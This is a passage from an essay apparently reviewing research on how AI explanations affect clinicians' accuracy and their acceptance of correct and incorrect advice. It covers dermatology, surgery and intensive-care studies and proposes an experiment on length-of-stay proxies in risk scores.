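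The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four forms of advice. All included the AI's prediction, and three added a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

| Form of advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
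| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Overall, written explanations helped most, raising accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. But this average depends on the AI being right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, an AI that gave written explanations but was right less than about 61% of the time would make people less accurate than they would be with no AI.

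A model that relies on a proxy can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most patients in one group, such as people with asthma whom a hospital sends home. A more persuasive explanation of the model's predictions does more harm to that group, because it makes clinicians more likely to accept the wrong ones.

The language model wrote its text to support a prediction that another model had already made. When that model misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. This described the photograph accurately but supported a wrong conclusion. Similarly, the exposure explanation for days in hospital gives a medical reason for a weight in the S-CRI that came from a regression.

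In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had to name skin diseases from photographs, a much harder task. The AI raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7), although chance could explain that difference. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch a bad explanation.

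This evidence of resistance is weaker than it looks, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Their accuracy could not fall much further, and it would not fall at all when a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

Xu and colleagues also counted participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. With two such cases, a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong, and so could look deferential. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did in the same task, which suggests that experience helps. But experience may offer less protection against a proxy, because clinicians have seen the same association on the wards.

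Physicians may also defer more when they see the AI's advice before making their own judgment. Among those who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice, though the order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

### Acceptance is not correctness

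Other studies measure whether clinicians accept advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. The system gave its result alone, with SHAP values, or with a clinical explanation. The clinical explanation increased acceptance the most, and acceptance correlated with trust and satisfaction.

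Higher acceptance of a model's advice is good only if the advice is right. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and that a new explanation raises acceptance from 60% to 80% for right and wrong ones alike. Clinicians will then accept 16 more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones, and all 20 will count as successes in a study that measures acceptance.

In a student thesis by Orlowska, clinicians saw advice with explanations on whether to admit patients with COVID-19. They followed it 86% of the time, although only half of the cases were classified correctly. Even if they accepted every correct recommendation, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. The sample was probably very small, since the published study from the same project, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, had ten clinicians.

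Presentation also affects trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on members of the public and medical students, and found that format often mattered more than content. Participants seemed to prefer text to charts. Readers could therefore trust a clear sentence about length of stay even if that variable does not belong in the rule.

Clinicians are often little more accurate when they see an explanation with an AI's prediction than when they see the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap could be due to chance.

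Clinicians may not look at an AI's explanations any more often when its advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while they chose drug and fluid doses for a mannequin with sepsis. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704 when it was safe). They looked at each explanation 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm a difference of that size. The physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they had looked at them.

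The explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so looking at them longer would not have revealed the problem. The physicians' final doses of a drug that raises blood pressure were still much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, so the physicians may have recognised them from experience alone.

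### What a clinician needs besides the explanation

Carriero and colleagues use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing data, predicting outcomes and explaining causes, and they class both SHAP values and readable formulas as descriptions. Descriptions can still help to audit a model or suggest hypotheses. Methods meant to give causal explanations need a causal diagram of all the relevant variables, which developers of clinical models rarely have.

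They also warn against judging a model's credibility by whether its terms make sense, since a model can be accurate even if one of its variables has the opposite sign to its true effect. Doctors noticed the asthma term because it did not seem to make sense, but its weight described the hospitals' data correctly and was dangerous only because of the model's intended use. A surprising sign is a good reason to investigate a model but does not prove that it is faulty, and a variable such as length of stay can be misleading even when it has the expected sign.

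To judge a care-process variable, a clinician therefore needs to know when staff record it, whose decision it reflects and what the hospital will do with the prediction. A weight or SHAP value does not include these facts. If the S-CRI's sheet described its first term as "total days, known at discharge", a surgeon could see the problem with using it on the second morning.

Whether surgeons would notice is unknown. None of these experiments put a care-process variable such as length of stay in a rule and asked clinicians to judge it, so the evidence is indirect. The biased X-ray models used age and body weight, and the false labels in the drug experiments came with no variables.

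A direct experiment would not be difficult. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a precedent, in which researchers shuffled the contributions of a model's variables in ten cases without telling the doctors. For length of stay, researchers could simulate patients whose stay has no effect on complications, fit a points score to them and show it to surgeons. Half of the surgeons, chosen at random, would also see when each variable becomes known. All of them would answer two questions, both with the correct answer "no": whether they could use the score on the second morning after an operation, and whether earlier discharge would prevent complications.
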